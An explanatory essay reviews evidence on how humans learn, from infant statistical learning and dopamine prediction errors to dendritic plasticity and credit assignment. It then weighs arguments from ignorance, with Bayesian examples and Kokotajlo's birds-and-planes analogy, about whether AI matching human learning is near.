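Researchers know some parts of how humans learn well and others hardly at all, so "nobody knows how humans learn" is too coarse a premise to reason from. The question can be divided into four levels: behaviour, algorithm, circuits and synapses. At the level of behaviour, psychologists ask what people learn from which experiences. An algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that turns those experiences into new behaviour. Circuits are the groups of nerve cells, or neurons, that carry out the procedure, and synapses are the connections through which one neuron influences another. Understanding one level does not mean understanding the others. A psychologist may know exactly what infants pick up from speech without knowing what procedure they use, and a physiologist may know how a synapse gets stronger without knowing why that synapse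 changed and its neighbour did not.

Most of the evidence about circuits and synapses comes from mice, rats and monkeys, since experimenters can rarely record from single cells in people.

### What infants pick up from speech

People learn a great deal without instruction or reward. In 1996 the psychologists Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants two minutes of synthetic speech. It consisted of four made-up words, such as *bidaku* and *golabu*, in random order and without pauses. The only clue to the word boundaries was the transitional probability, which measures how reliably one syllable follows another:

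P(*Y* after *X*) = (number of times *XY* occurs) / (number of times *X* occurs)

The probability that one syllable would follow another was 1 inside a word, because *da* always followed *bi*, and about 1/3 across a boundary, because any of the three other words could come next. The infants then listened longer to sequences that straddled a boundary than to the made-up words, which suggests that the words had become familiar. Other researchers have found similar "statistical learning" with musical tones and visual shapes.

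The ability is well established, but the algorithm behind it is not. An infant might track transitions, or might store recurring chunks whole and forget the rest. Both procedures predict much the same listening times.

Psychologists also disagree about how much grammar a child could learn from input alone. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that, under certain assumptions, no learner can acquire even relatively simple languages just from hearing them, as Carvalho and Lampinen recount in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025). The proof strengthened the case that some precursors of language are innate. But Carvalho and Lampinen point out that language models have since learned, from human-like quantities of text, complex features of syntax that linguists had taken as evidence for innate structure. So a learner can acquire those features without innate grammar, though infants may not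 learn them that way.

### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Learning from reward is where neuroscientists have come closest to matching an algorithm with a signal in the brain. The algorithm comes from reinforcement learning and uses the reward prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V* is the value of a situation (the total future reward the learner expects from it), and γ is the discount for later rewards. A positive δ means that things turned out better than the learner expected.

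Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. At first the light has no value, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the light's value rises by a tenth of the error each time, it will be 0.1 after one trial, 0.19 after two and about 0.88 after twenty. By then the juice produces an error of only 0.12. The light comes without warning, so it now produces an error too, which is 0.9 × 0.88, or about 0.79, if γ = 0.9. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −0.88.

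In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons, cells that release the chemical dopamine across large areas of the brain. The neurons responded to unexpected juice. After training, they responded instead to the cue that predicted the juice, and they briefly stopped firing when the juice did not come. Later experiments showed that dopamine activity can cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

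In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival account in *Science*, in which animals look backwards from a reward to whatever came before it and compare how often a cue precedes rewards with how often the cue occurs anyway. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The two accounts often predict the same dopamine activity, so the team looked for cases where they differ. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times with no cue. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should hold steady or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The response grew, as the rival account predicts.

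In 2025 Naoshige Uchida, Samuel Gershman and colleagues reported an experiment that the backward-looking model could not explain. Mice learned that an odour predicted water and then began to receive extra water. Their dopamine response to the odour declined if the extra water came without warning, but did not change if a separate cue preceded it. A prediction-error model could explain this difference, provided it represented the gaps between trials in a suitable way. This condition matters because the prediction-error formula does not specify what an animal treats as "now" and "next", and a theorist who can choose these freely can fit a wide range of results. Neuroscientists agree that dopamine helps to drive learning from reward, but they disagree about what it computes.

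### Memory consolidation and replay

After an experience, a process called consolidation makes the new memory stable. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, is central to this process. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, though he kept many from years before. Yet he improved with practice at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he did not remember practising. Human learning therefore includes at least two processes that depend on different brain circuits.

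Some neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular location. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that place cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. This replay often occurs during sharp-wave ripples, short synchronised bursts of activity in sleep or rest. To test whether the bursts matter for memory, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted them electrically in rats resting after training. They reported in 2009 that these rats were worse at remembering where to find food than rats given the same stimulation outside the ripples.

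The role of the ripples in awake animals is less clear. Girardeau says researchers still debate it, in Mesa (2026), *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, a news report on an experiment by Noguchi and colleagues. The team recorded voltage in mouse place cells' dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's input. When a mouse entered a new virtual environment, the outer dendrites encoded the new reward locations before the cell body did. When only the rewards moved, the dendrites retained information about the old sites. Dendrites that had been active together during navigation also stayed coordinated during the ripples afterwards. Girardeau cautions that neurons in this region are so densely connected that some of the apparently independent activity in a dendrite could come from the surrounding network.

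Such a separation might help an animal learn something new without losing what it already knew. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) describes a computer model in which dendrites and inhibitory neurons restrict where synapses change, so that overlapping groups of neurons can store different things. The model shows that this mechanism could work, but not that brains use it.

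### How synapses change

Most neuroscientists think that people store what they learn mainly as changes in the strength of synapses. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of electrical stimulation could strengthen synapses in a rabbit's hippocampus for hours. Some of the most direct evidence linking such changes to memory came in 2014, when Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues trained rats to fear the stimulation of certain nerve fibres by pairing it with a shock. Weakening the synapses of those fibres removed the fear response, and strengthening them again brought it back.

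Learning as it ordinarily happens is harder to observe. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* (2022) still called it a great unsolved question whether lasting changes in synapses occur amid the variable activity of a living brain, because most of the evidence came from slices of tissue under precisely repeated stimulation. Microscopes that can follow the same synapses in a living mouse for weeks have since improved the evidence a good deal.

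In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed what became the classic rule for when a synapse strengthens, which is that it does so when its input helps to make the receiving neuron fire. This can't be the only rule, because some synapses in the hippocampus strengthen after a single prolonged electrical event in the dendrites, according to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023). The input and the event can be seconds apart, in either order. That is a plausible basis for learning a place from one visit, which is difficult to explain with a rule that requires many precisely timed pairings.

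Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, found that a single neuron follows more than one plasticity rule. Dolan (2025), in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*, describes the experiment. Over two weeks, mice learned to press a lever for water when they heard a tone, while the researchers watched individual synapses in the motor cortex, which controls movement. One fluorescent sensor detected the chemical glutamate arriving at a synapse, and another detected calcium in the receiving neuron, a sign that the neuron was active. The team compared apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain, with basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body.

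Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, much as Hebb's rule predicts. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours. When the researchers prevented some of the neurons from firing, strengthening diminished in the basal dendrites but continued in the apical ones.

This intervention is the best evidence in the study, because the other results are correlations between activity and later strengthening. The glutamate sensor also registers only the release of glutamate, not how strongly the receiving neuron responds, according to *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* (2024), an earlier study of the same task. Still, *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) had already reported a similar division in another part of the mouse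 brain. After mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it grew in the outermost apical branches but not in the basal dendrites. Neither study involved human neurons, and the neuroscientist Daniel Tornero suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Synapses in individual neurons do not follow a single strategy during learning* (2025) that the processes might be slightly different in people.

### Why backpropagation is hard to place in a brain

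The two rules from the lever experiment help to predict which synapses will change, but they don't explain what ensures that the changes make the mouse better at the task. Both rules depend on activity at the synapse, near it or in its own neuron, and neither refers to whether the mouse got its water. Takaki Komiyama, the senior researcher, therefore goes too far when he says in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the experiment "fundamentally changes" our understanding of credit assignment in the brain.

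Backpropagation does ensure this in artificial networks, at least for small steps, because it calculates how each weight affects the error. Neuroscientists have long doubted that a brain could do the same calculation. The phone-bill example with two weights shows one reason. To correct *w*, the program had to multiply the error by *v*, the weight between *w* and the output. A program can look up *v*, but a synapse has no access to the strength of another synapse further along, and signals cross most synapses in only one direction. The brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that continued to match the forward ones as they changed.

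Timing is another difficulty. An artificial network computes its output first and sends errors back in a separate phase. Neurons in a living animal receive new input all the time, so an error signal passing through them could interfere with what they were doing. *Local processors* (2026), a review of dendrites and AI, adds that backpropagation takes a lot of computation because it requires a new calculation for the entire network at every step.

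A single signal sent to every neuron, as dopamine seems to be, would avoid these problems, but learning would be slow. If a million neurons vary their activity and the animal gets a reward, it would take a great many trials to separate each neuron's contribution from the effects of all the others. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls such learning workable but inefficient. Theorists have therefore looked for ways to give each neuron its own signal without the implausible parts of backpropagation.

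One approach is to stop requiring the backward connections to match the forward ones. In the phone-bill example, a feedback connection of strength 1 instead of 2 would give a slope of −4 for *w* instead of −8, which is the wrong size but has the right sign. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that small networks can learn even when the feedback strengths are random, because the forward weights gradually become roughly aligned with them. The method has done much worse on harder tasks, such as recognising objects in large collections of photographs.

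In a 2020 review, Lillicrap and other colleagues suggested that the brain might encode errors as differences in activity. For example, if input from the senses makes a neuron fire 10 times a second and feedback from later stages raises this to 12, the difference of 2 could serve as the neuron's error signal. Its synapses could then change in proportion to that difference, using only local information. The review argued that feedback connections, which are common in the cortex, could approximate backpropagation in this way, but it did not show that they do.

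Other models put the comparison inside the dendrites. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) simulated neurons whose apical dendrites receive excitation from higher areas and inhibition from nearby cells, with the difference acting as the error. The network could adjust the right synapses across several layers. This is encouraging for a theory that obeys strict biological constraints, although the network's designers chose the wiring that made it work.

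### Changing the activity before the weights

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that approximating backpropagation is the wrong goal. They point out that brains need fewer exposures to learn something than networks trained with backpropagation, and that new learning interferes less with old. In their alternative, "prospective configuration", the neurons first settle into the pattern of activity that the network should have produced, and the synapses then change to make that pattern permanent. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the new activity follows.

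Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has hurt its ear. It should lower its expectation of the sound but still expect the smell as much as before. A network with three weights, all starting at 1, can show the difference. The sight of the river, with value 1, activates a middle neuron through one weight, and the middle neuron predicts the sound and the smell through the other two. Both predictions start at 1, but the correct value for the sound is now 0.

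With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation lowers both the weight to the middle neuron and the weight to the sound from 1 to 0.8. On the next visit, the middle neuron's activity is 0.8, the prediction for the sound is 0.64 and the prediction for the smell is 0.8. The bear's correct expectation of salmon is now weaker because it depends partly on the weight to the middle neuron, which the prediction for the sound also uses.

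With prospective configuration, the middle neuron first settles at 2/3, the value that minimizes the sum of three squared mismatches: between the neuron and its input, between the predicted and actual sound, and between the predicted and actual smell. At that value the smell prediction would be too low, so the weight to the smell rises to 1.04, while the other two weights fall to 0.93 and 0.91. On the next visit the predictions are 0.85 for the sound and 0.97 for the smell. The sound prediction improves more slowly than under backpropagation at this step size, but the unwanted change in the smell prediction is about a sixth of the wanted change in the sound prediction, rather than more than half.

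Song and colleagues found the same advantage in larger simulations. In a 15-layer network that learned to classify images, errors fell faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation. Both networks would make the same predictions if they had the same weights, so only the learning procedure differed. They also report that their principle reproduces patterns from human and rat experiments on movement, fear and reward that backpropagation does not explain. But fitting past experiments is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, and nobody has observed a brain settle into a new configuration and then store it. Three members of the team, including Song and Millidge, own shares in a company that designs AI hardware.

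### Testing for individual teaching signals

To test any of these theories, an experimenter has to know whether a given neuron should become more or less active. In ordinary learning, nobody knows this. Valerio Francioni, who worked in Harnett's laboratory at MIT, explains that even with a complete recording of a piano student's brain, he would not know which neurons to adjust to make the student play better.

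Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by choosing how each neuron would affect the task. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and made a striped pattern on a screen rotate according to the first group's activity minus the second's. The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle, so more activity in the first group helped and more in the second hurt. Six mice learned the task, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

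The team measured activity near the cell body and further out in the apical dendrite, and calculated how far each dendritic signal was above or below what the cell's own activity would predict. This difference moved in opposite directions in the helpful and harmful neurons, whereas it should move the same way in both if the brain broadcast one error signal to all neurons. As the pattern approached the target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the harmful ones, and when it moved away the relationship reversed. All six mice showed this. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

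The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best evidence so far that neurons in the cortex receive individual teaching signals. It is not evidence that the brain uses backpropagation as engineers do, because the signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also faint. Using the dendritic differences just before the end of a trial, a statistical classifier could tell successful trials from failures only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

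It is also uncertain whether these signals instruct synapses to change. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether they are instead part of the brain's moment-to-moment computation. The suppression experiment doesn't rule out either possibility, because the inhibitory cells also made the neurons less active overall, and that alone might have disrupted learning. The source of the signals is unknown too. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the brain instructs neurons several steps away from the action, which is the part of credit assignment that is difficult in deep networks.

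Other parts of the brain may have other solutions. The cerebellum, which fine-tunes movement, receives graded error signals through dedicated fibres, but researchers do not agree on how its synapses use them. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* (2019) finds that existing data on eye movements do not support a proposed rule that contradicts the consensus.

### Can anyone infer the mechanism from behaviour?

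More work might close these gaps, or there might be a limit to how much anyone can find out. Turing raised the second possibility in 1950 with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the rest. Trying every number would take more than 600 million years. Turing was replying to people who thought that humans could not be machines because nobody had found complete laws of human behaviour. His program followed laws that an observer could not find either, so failing to find laws did not show that there were none.

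Later writers have extended the remark into "Turing's Wager", the claim that nobody could work out a detailed mathematical model of the brain in a reasonable time, since a brain is more complicated than a small program. But Turing's program wasn't hard to predict because of its complexity, since even a short program can be unpredictable to any observer if it works like a good cryptographic function.

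*How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical version of the worry. An imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, has an error-free list of situations and the behaviour a system showed in each. Dr. Conjectura looks for an explanation that fits the list, either a description of what the system computes or an algorithm for computing it. If explanations can be any length, the task can be uncomputable. If they have to be short enough to publish, the task is computable but intractable in general.

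Dr. Conjectura's task remains intractable even if an explanation has to fit only half of the observations, or if the system is a very simple machine with few internal states. But a scientist who came across a fitting explanation could check it quickly. Rich and colleagues conclude that no efficient fixed procedure will generate explanations of the mind, and they recommend that cognitive scientists use many different approaches.

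That advice is sensible, and the theorems support it better than they support pessimism. The proofs of intractability hold for some of the languages in which Dr. Conjectura might describe a system, and nobody has shown that the best language for describing people is one of them. Real scientists can also examine the brain, but Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, argue that complexity may limit this approach too. They consider the lack of robust matches between brain measures and behaviour to be the rule, but say only that it may sometimes be impossible to explain behaviour in terms of the brain. Francioni and colleagues avoided this problem in one case by creating the match between brain and behaviour themselves, though only for about ten neurons.

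### What narrow tasks can hide

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, attributes much of the difficulty of understanding human learning to the experiments. He and Wilka Carvalho of Harvard argue that a narrow laboratory task can mislead because several mechanisms may produce the same behaviour in it. For example, people who learn which of two or three pictures brings a reward seem to use reinforcement learning. But Anne Collins found in 2024 that simple association combined with working memory, which holds information briefly, might produce the same choices. The two explanations make different predictions only when there are more pictures than a person can easily keep in mind.

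Credit assignment has the same problem. Suppose a student learns the way to a music school, notices a café just off the route, and later wants coffee. A learner that stores predictions about familiar routes will respond quickly but won't find the café, while one that plans every journey afresh will find it but respond slowly. People in such experiments respond quickly and still find it. Carvalho and colleagues propose that people do this by rehearsing possible detours in advance and storing the results. Earlier experiments used worlds of about 13 locations, where planning is so easy that nobody could have distinguished it from retrieving a stored answer.

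A narrow task can also make an animal look like a poor learner. Mice typically need about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to reach 67% accuracy on a standard two-choice task. When Rosenberg and colleagues let mice explore a labyrinth with 63 junctions, the mice found an efficient route to the water within hours, after about ten rewards. Carvalho and Lampinen describe this as learning roughly 1,000 times faster, but concede that comparing learning rates across such different tasks may not be meaningful. Even so, the contrast shows that a single figure for how fast an animal learns can be misleading.

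In a separate essay, *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Lampinen warns researchers against "setting your own homework". Someone who believes that the mind works by logic will tend to design a logic puzzle, build a logical model that solves it and take the success as support for that belief. Most everyday problems lack such a clear structure, and the best way to solve many problems at once may differ from the best way to solve any one of them. Lampinen admits he has made this mistake himself. He recommends keeping simple experiments but also requiring models to perform a wide range of realistic tasks.

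One commenter on the essay objects that people in narrow experiments have already spent their lives in rich surroundings. A well-chosen artificial image can therefore reveal how their visual system came to work, and a model that reacts differently to it has learned a different solution. This is a good defence of experiments on abilities that people already have, but it helps less when the subject is learning itself. The experimenter then observes how someone learns the narrow task, which may not be how they learn anything else. The experiments with the lever and the striped pattern have the same drawback. They gave researchers enough control to observe individual synapses and neurons, but researchers do not know whether a mouse finding its way home, or a child learning to talk, learns by the same rules.

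The table sorts the main findings by level. Credit assignment has a separate row because it connects what happens at a synapse to success in a task.

| | Well supported | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | Infants detect statistical patterns in speech without instruction | How much of grammar is innate | Which findings from narrow tasks hold in everyday learning |
| **Algorithm** | Dopamine activity often resembles a reward prediction error and can drive learning | Whether dopamine signals prediction errors or helps animals trace the causes of rewards | What full procedure people use to learn a language or a complex skill |
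| **Circuit** | People need the hippocampus to form lasting memories of facts and events; interrupting ripples impairs memory in rats | What ripples do in waking animals, compared with sleeping ones | How the circuits for different kinds of learning work together |
| **Synapse** | Learning changes synaptic strength, and altering synapses can remove and restore a fear response in rats | How far dendrites act independently of the surrounding network | Whether human neurons follow the rules found in mice, and why one neuron uses several |
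| **Credit assignment** | In one task, neurons in the mouse cortex received different signals depending on whether they helped or hurt | Whether the brain approximates backpropagation or settles its activity first | Where the signals come from, whether they change synapses, and how credit reaches neurons far from the action |

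## Deciding whether the missing knowledge counts as evidence

In the denying argument, unknowns like those in the table's last column are a reason to think that machines will fall short of people. Logic textbooks have long listed arguments from ignorance as fallacies, yet people use them every day and are often right. The philosopher Douglas Walton gives the example of a passenger who concludes that the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle does not stop at Hatfield because the timetable does not mention Hatfield. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1995) defends many inferences of this kind and rejects others.

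### When a failed search is evidence

Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, quotes Walton's general form of the argument. In plain words, it is:

1. If A were true, people would know that A is true.
2. People do not know that A is true.
3. Therefore, A is not true.

Whether missing knowledge counts as evidence depends on premise 1. The premise holds for the timetable, which lists every stop, but not for a historian who concludes that Aristotle never discussed a subject because no surviving work mentions it, even though some of his works have been lost. Safety tests fall in between. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) discusses Walton's example of quintozene, a fungicide that someone declares harmless because nobody has proved that it harms people. Walton finds this reasonable because the conclusion rests partly on what scientists learned from experiments. If nobody had tested quintozene,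 the lack of proof would give no reason to think it safe.

The denying argument fits this form badly because its conclusion is about machines, while the missing knowledge is about people. To connect the two, premise 1 would have to be "If machines could learn as well as people, somebody would know how people learn," which hardly anyone would assert.

Most searches are less reliable than a timetable, so negative evidence comes in degrees. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples of the fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. They use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It compares how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if a rival hypothesis is true. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio,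 and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the evidence may seem.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, apply this to drug tests. Suppose a drug is as likely to be toxic as safe, and a test detects 70% of toxic drugs but raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. A positive result makes it 93% probable that the drug is toxic, while a clean result makes it only 76% probable that the drug is safe. If the test detected just 10% of toxic drugs, a clean result would raise the probability of safety from 50% to 51%.

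People without training in statistics seem to reason roughly this way. In one of Hahn and colleagues' experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated arguments from 0 to 10. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.6, compared with 3.2 for those from unreliable sources. Whether the evidence was positive (4.5) or negative (4.3) made much less difference.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the same theorem to argue against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If bears usually leave tracks in the snow, a cabin owner who finds none has some evidence that no bear came, but only if the owner looked for them. And if a friend covers up every track, the owner will find none whether or not a bear came, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

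A searcher also needs to know how good the search was. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) describes a shopper who smells no durian, a fruit with a powerful odour, and suspects that the shop has none. The shopper then sniffs a mandarin, which confirms that their nose works. Researchers who have failed to find a learning mechanism can make a similar check by asking whether the same methods have uncovered other mechanisms that are about as hard to find.

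### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that machines able to match human learning are either near or far off, and that someone gives each possibility a probability of 50%. This person then considers the fact that human learning looks mysterious. If the machines are far off, the probability that it would look mysterious might be 0.99. If they are near, it might be 0.95, because engineers could get there by another route and leave the brain unexplained. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, and the probability of "far" becomes

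0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The lack of a full explanation of human learning has raised the probability that the machines are far off by one percentage point. Finding such an explanation would have lowered that probability much more, to 17%, because on the same numbers an explanation had a probability of 0.01 if the machines are far off and 0.05 if they are near.

The figure of 0.95 may be too high, because progress in AI helps neuroscientists, who took the idea of a reward prediction error from reinforcement learning. Using 0.8 instead raises the probability of "far" only to 55%. Ten mysteries, each with a ratio of 1.04, would together raise it from 50% to 60% if they were independent. But if evolution tends to produce designs that people find hard to follow, that one cause accounts for most of the mysteries, and the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

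Now suppose that machines need some particular property to match human learning, and that researchers have looked for it for a long time without success. If the property is hard to find, the probability of this failure might be 0.9. If it is easy to find, the search would probably have succeeded, so the probability of failure might be only 0.3. Someone who began with even odds should now give "hard" a probability of

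0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

Someone who began at 10% should move to 25%. If a second team failed with entirely different methods, and the same probabilities applied, the person who began with even odds would reach 90%. A second team that repeated the first team's methods would add much less evidence.

Both calculations start from something people do not know. The failed search is stronger evidence because it would probably have succeeded if the property had been easy to find, whereas human learning would probably look mysterious in either case.

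### Birds, brains and planes

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks most arguments from the mysteries of the brain are of the weaker kind. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he argues that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are almost no evidence that transformative AI (roughly, AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) will be hard to build.

In an imagined dispute from the late 1800s, an optimist says that inventors will build a flying machine within a few years of having an engine as powerful for its weight as a bird's muscles. A pessimist replies that birds flap while the proposed machines have propellers, that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. The pessimist's points were all true, but the optimist was still right. In the modern version, the optimist expects human-level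 AI a few years after engineers can train a neural network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. The pessimist replies that the brain probably does not use backpropagation and that people learn from less data.

Before looking for figures, Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines had determined when people first flew. The engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a ratio close to that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected data on other engines of the period. Their power-to-weight ratio had been improving for decades, and powered flight arrived at about the time it reached the level of bird muscle.

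The data are incomplete because Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of an entire locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was about half of that. The figure for birds comes from a single species. These problems would not change the trend much, since an error by a factor of two is small compared with the improvement in engines. Kokotajlo also estimates that human muscle at its best delivers only about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, so the first aeroplane engines may also have been the first to be much better than a pedalling pilot.

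Kokotajlo argues that evolution could produce a mysterious brain even if a simple design could do the same work, because people find most evolved things hard to understand. Before the Wright brothers, people who watched buzzards glide without moving their wings guessed that the birds were drawing some lifting essence from the air, and engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight. He also gives reasons specific to brains. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth harder, so evolution favoured intricate designs that fit into a small space. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal more chances to die before it reproduced, so instincts replaced some learning. Refinements required almost no extra search, because natural selection was already sorting through millions of individuals in every generation. An animal with a blank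 but powerful brain might also have no interest in reproducing, so much of the brain's complexity may shape the animal's goals rather than its abilities.

The disadvantages of a larger brain and a longer childhood are hard to dispute, while the suggestion about goals is more of a conjecture. Together, these reasons suggest that human learning would very probably look mysterious even if capable machines were near, but they do not show that a simple design exists.

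### Objections to the analogy

Kokotajlo chose his variable before he saw the data, but he already knew that aeroplanes had succeeded when he chose flight as his case. By contrast, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid, although the stars prove that fusion is possible and physicists have known since the 1950s roughly what combination of temperature, density and confinement time a reactor needs. Flight may also have been unusually easy to achieve, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once. Kokotajlo himself calls the case of flight weak evidence and wants a study of other inventions with natural counterparts.

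Another objection is that the Wright brothers did study birds. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built a similar control into their machines. They also tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Kokotajlo replies that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened.

The history of Samuel Langley's aeroplane supports only part of this reply. Its engine had about four times the power of the Wrights' at a similar weight, but the aeroplane still fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Perhaps somebody else would soon have solved the remaining problems if the Wrights had not, but this can't be tested. Kokotajlo's own example of a crude design made possible by a powerful engine has rotors and a low centre of gravity. As he later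 acknowledged, a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable, so its builder would still need to solve the problem of control. The Wrights needed a few principles of flight, some of which they could observe in birds, but not a full account of how birds fly. Builders of AI may likewise need some knowledge of learning, but far less than a theory of the brain.

The most serious doubt is about which variables matter. Physics shows that an aeroplane needs a certain amount of power to keep its weight in the air, which is why power-to-weight ratio matters for flight. Nobody has derived a similar requirement for learning. Kokotajlo takes the key variables to be network size and length of training, but he doesn't argue for them in the essay and deliberately leaves both terms vague. He claims that larger networks and longer training make a working design easier to find, not that every design will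 work if engineers make it bigger. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. If something else matters more, such as the kind of experience a learner gets, then matching the size of the brain may not bring human-level learning within reach.

These objections weaken the prediction that human-level AI will arrive soon after networks reach the size of a brain, but they give much less support to the pessimist. Even if flight is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, human learning could still look mysterious whether capable machines were near or far off.

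### Necessity and difficulty

Kokotajlo thinks an argument from a property of the brain can be sound. It must show that AI probably needs the property, and that engineers will not find it soon after they can build large enough systems and train them for long enough.

Some of the biggest gaps in our knowledge of human learning concern mechanisms that machines don't need in order to learn. Neuroscientists do not know how the brain assigns credit to neurons far from an action, but artificial networks can learn without that knowledge by using backpropagation. In other cases, whether the missing knowledge matters depends on what limit the sceptic claims. If "learning as well as a human" includes learning from as little experience, then a machine must match human sample efficiency by definition. But a machine that needs more data might still be able to do a person's job.

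*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) offers a way to identify properties of human intelligence that machines might not need. Thomas Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton University, traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to three limits: people have short lives, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents directly into someone else's. They cope by learning quickly, breaking problems into parts and teaching one another. A machine may have many lifetimes of experience and far more processors, and engineers can copy what one machine has learned into another.

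Griffiths gives the example of a Rubik's cube, which people solve through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. The fastest solvers' methods take around 50 moves. Computer searches have shown that 20 are always enough, and the shortest solutions aren't organised around such goals. So solving the cube doesn't require intermediate goals, even though they are very useful to people. But the cube is a favourable example because it has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, and few human jobs are like that. Griffiths also points out that some machines do face human limits, including those that must adapt quickly to a new user, work in a science with little data, or explore space with little contact with Earth. A sceptic has a better chance of showing that rapid learning is necessary for these tasks.

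Kokotajlo applies both requirements to sample efficiency. Aeroplanes fly, even though birds would probably die if they used energy as wastefully. Similarly, the weak version of the argument fails because capable AI need not be far off even if people learn from much less data than machines and this matters greatly to people.

The better version of the argument begins with why AI would need to learn efficiently to transform the world. Driving lorries and answering calls provide plenty of data, but automating them will not transform the world. Automating the management of companies and the leadership of armies might, but a slow learner in those jobs would make expensive mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it acquired them. The argument then gives three reasons to think efficient learning is hard to achieve: researchers have looked for more efficient methods for decades,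 larger networks become more efficient but not quickly enough, and a search like evolution's would cost too much.

Kokotajlo considers this a good argument but does not accept it. He made up the supporting claims because they sounded plausible, and he thinks some of them are false. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as persuasively that flying machines needed the energy efficiency of birds, or that nobody would soon learn to control them. Both arguments would have been wrong, because efficiency was not necessary enough, and control not difficult enough, to prevent flight.

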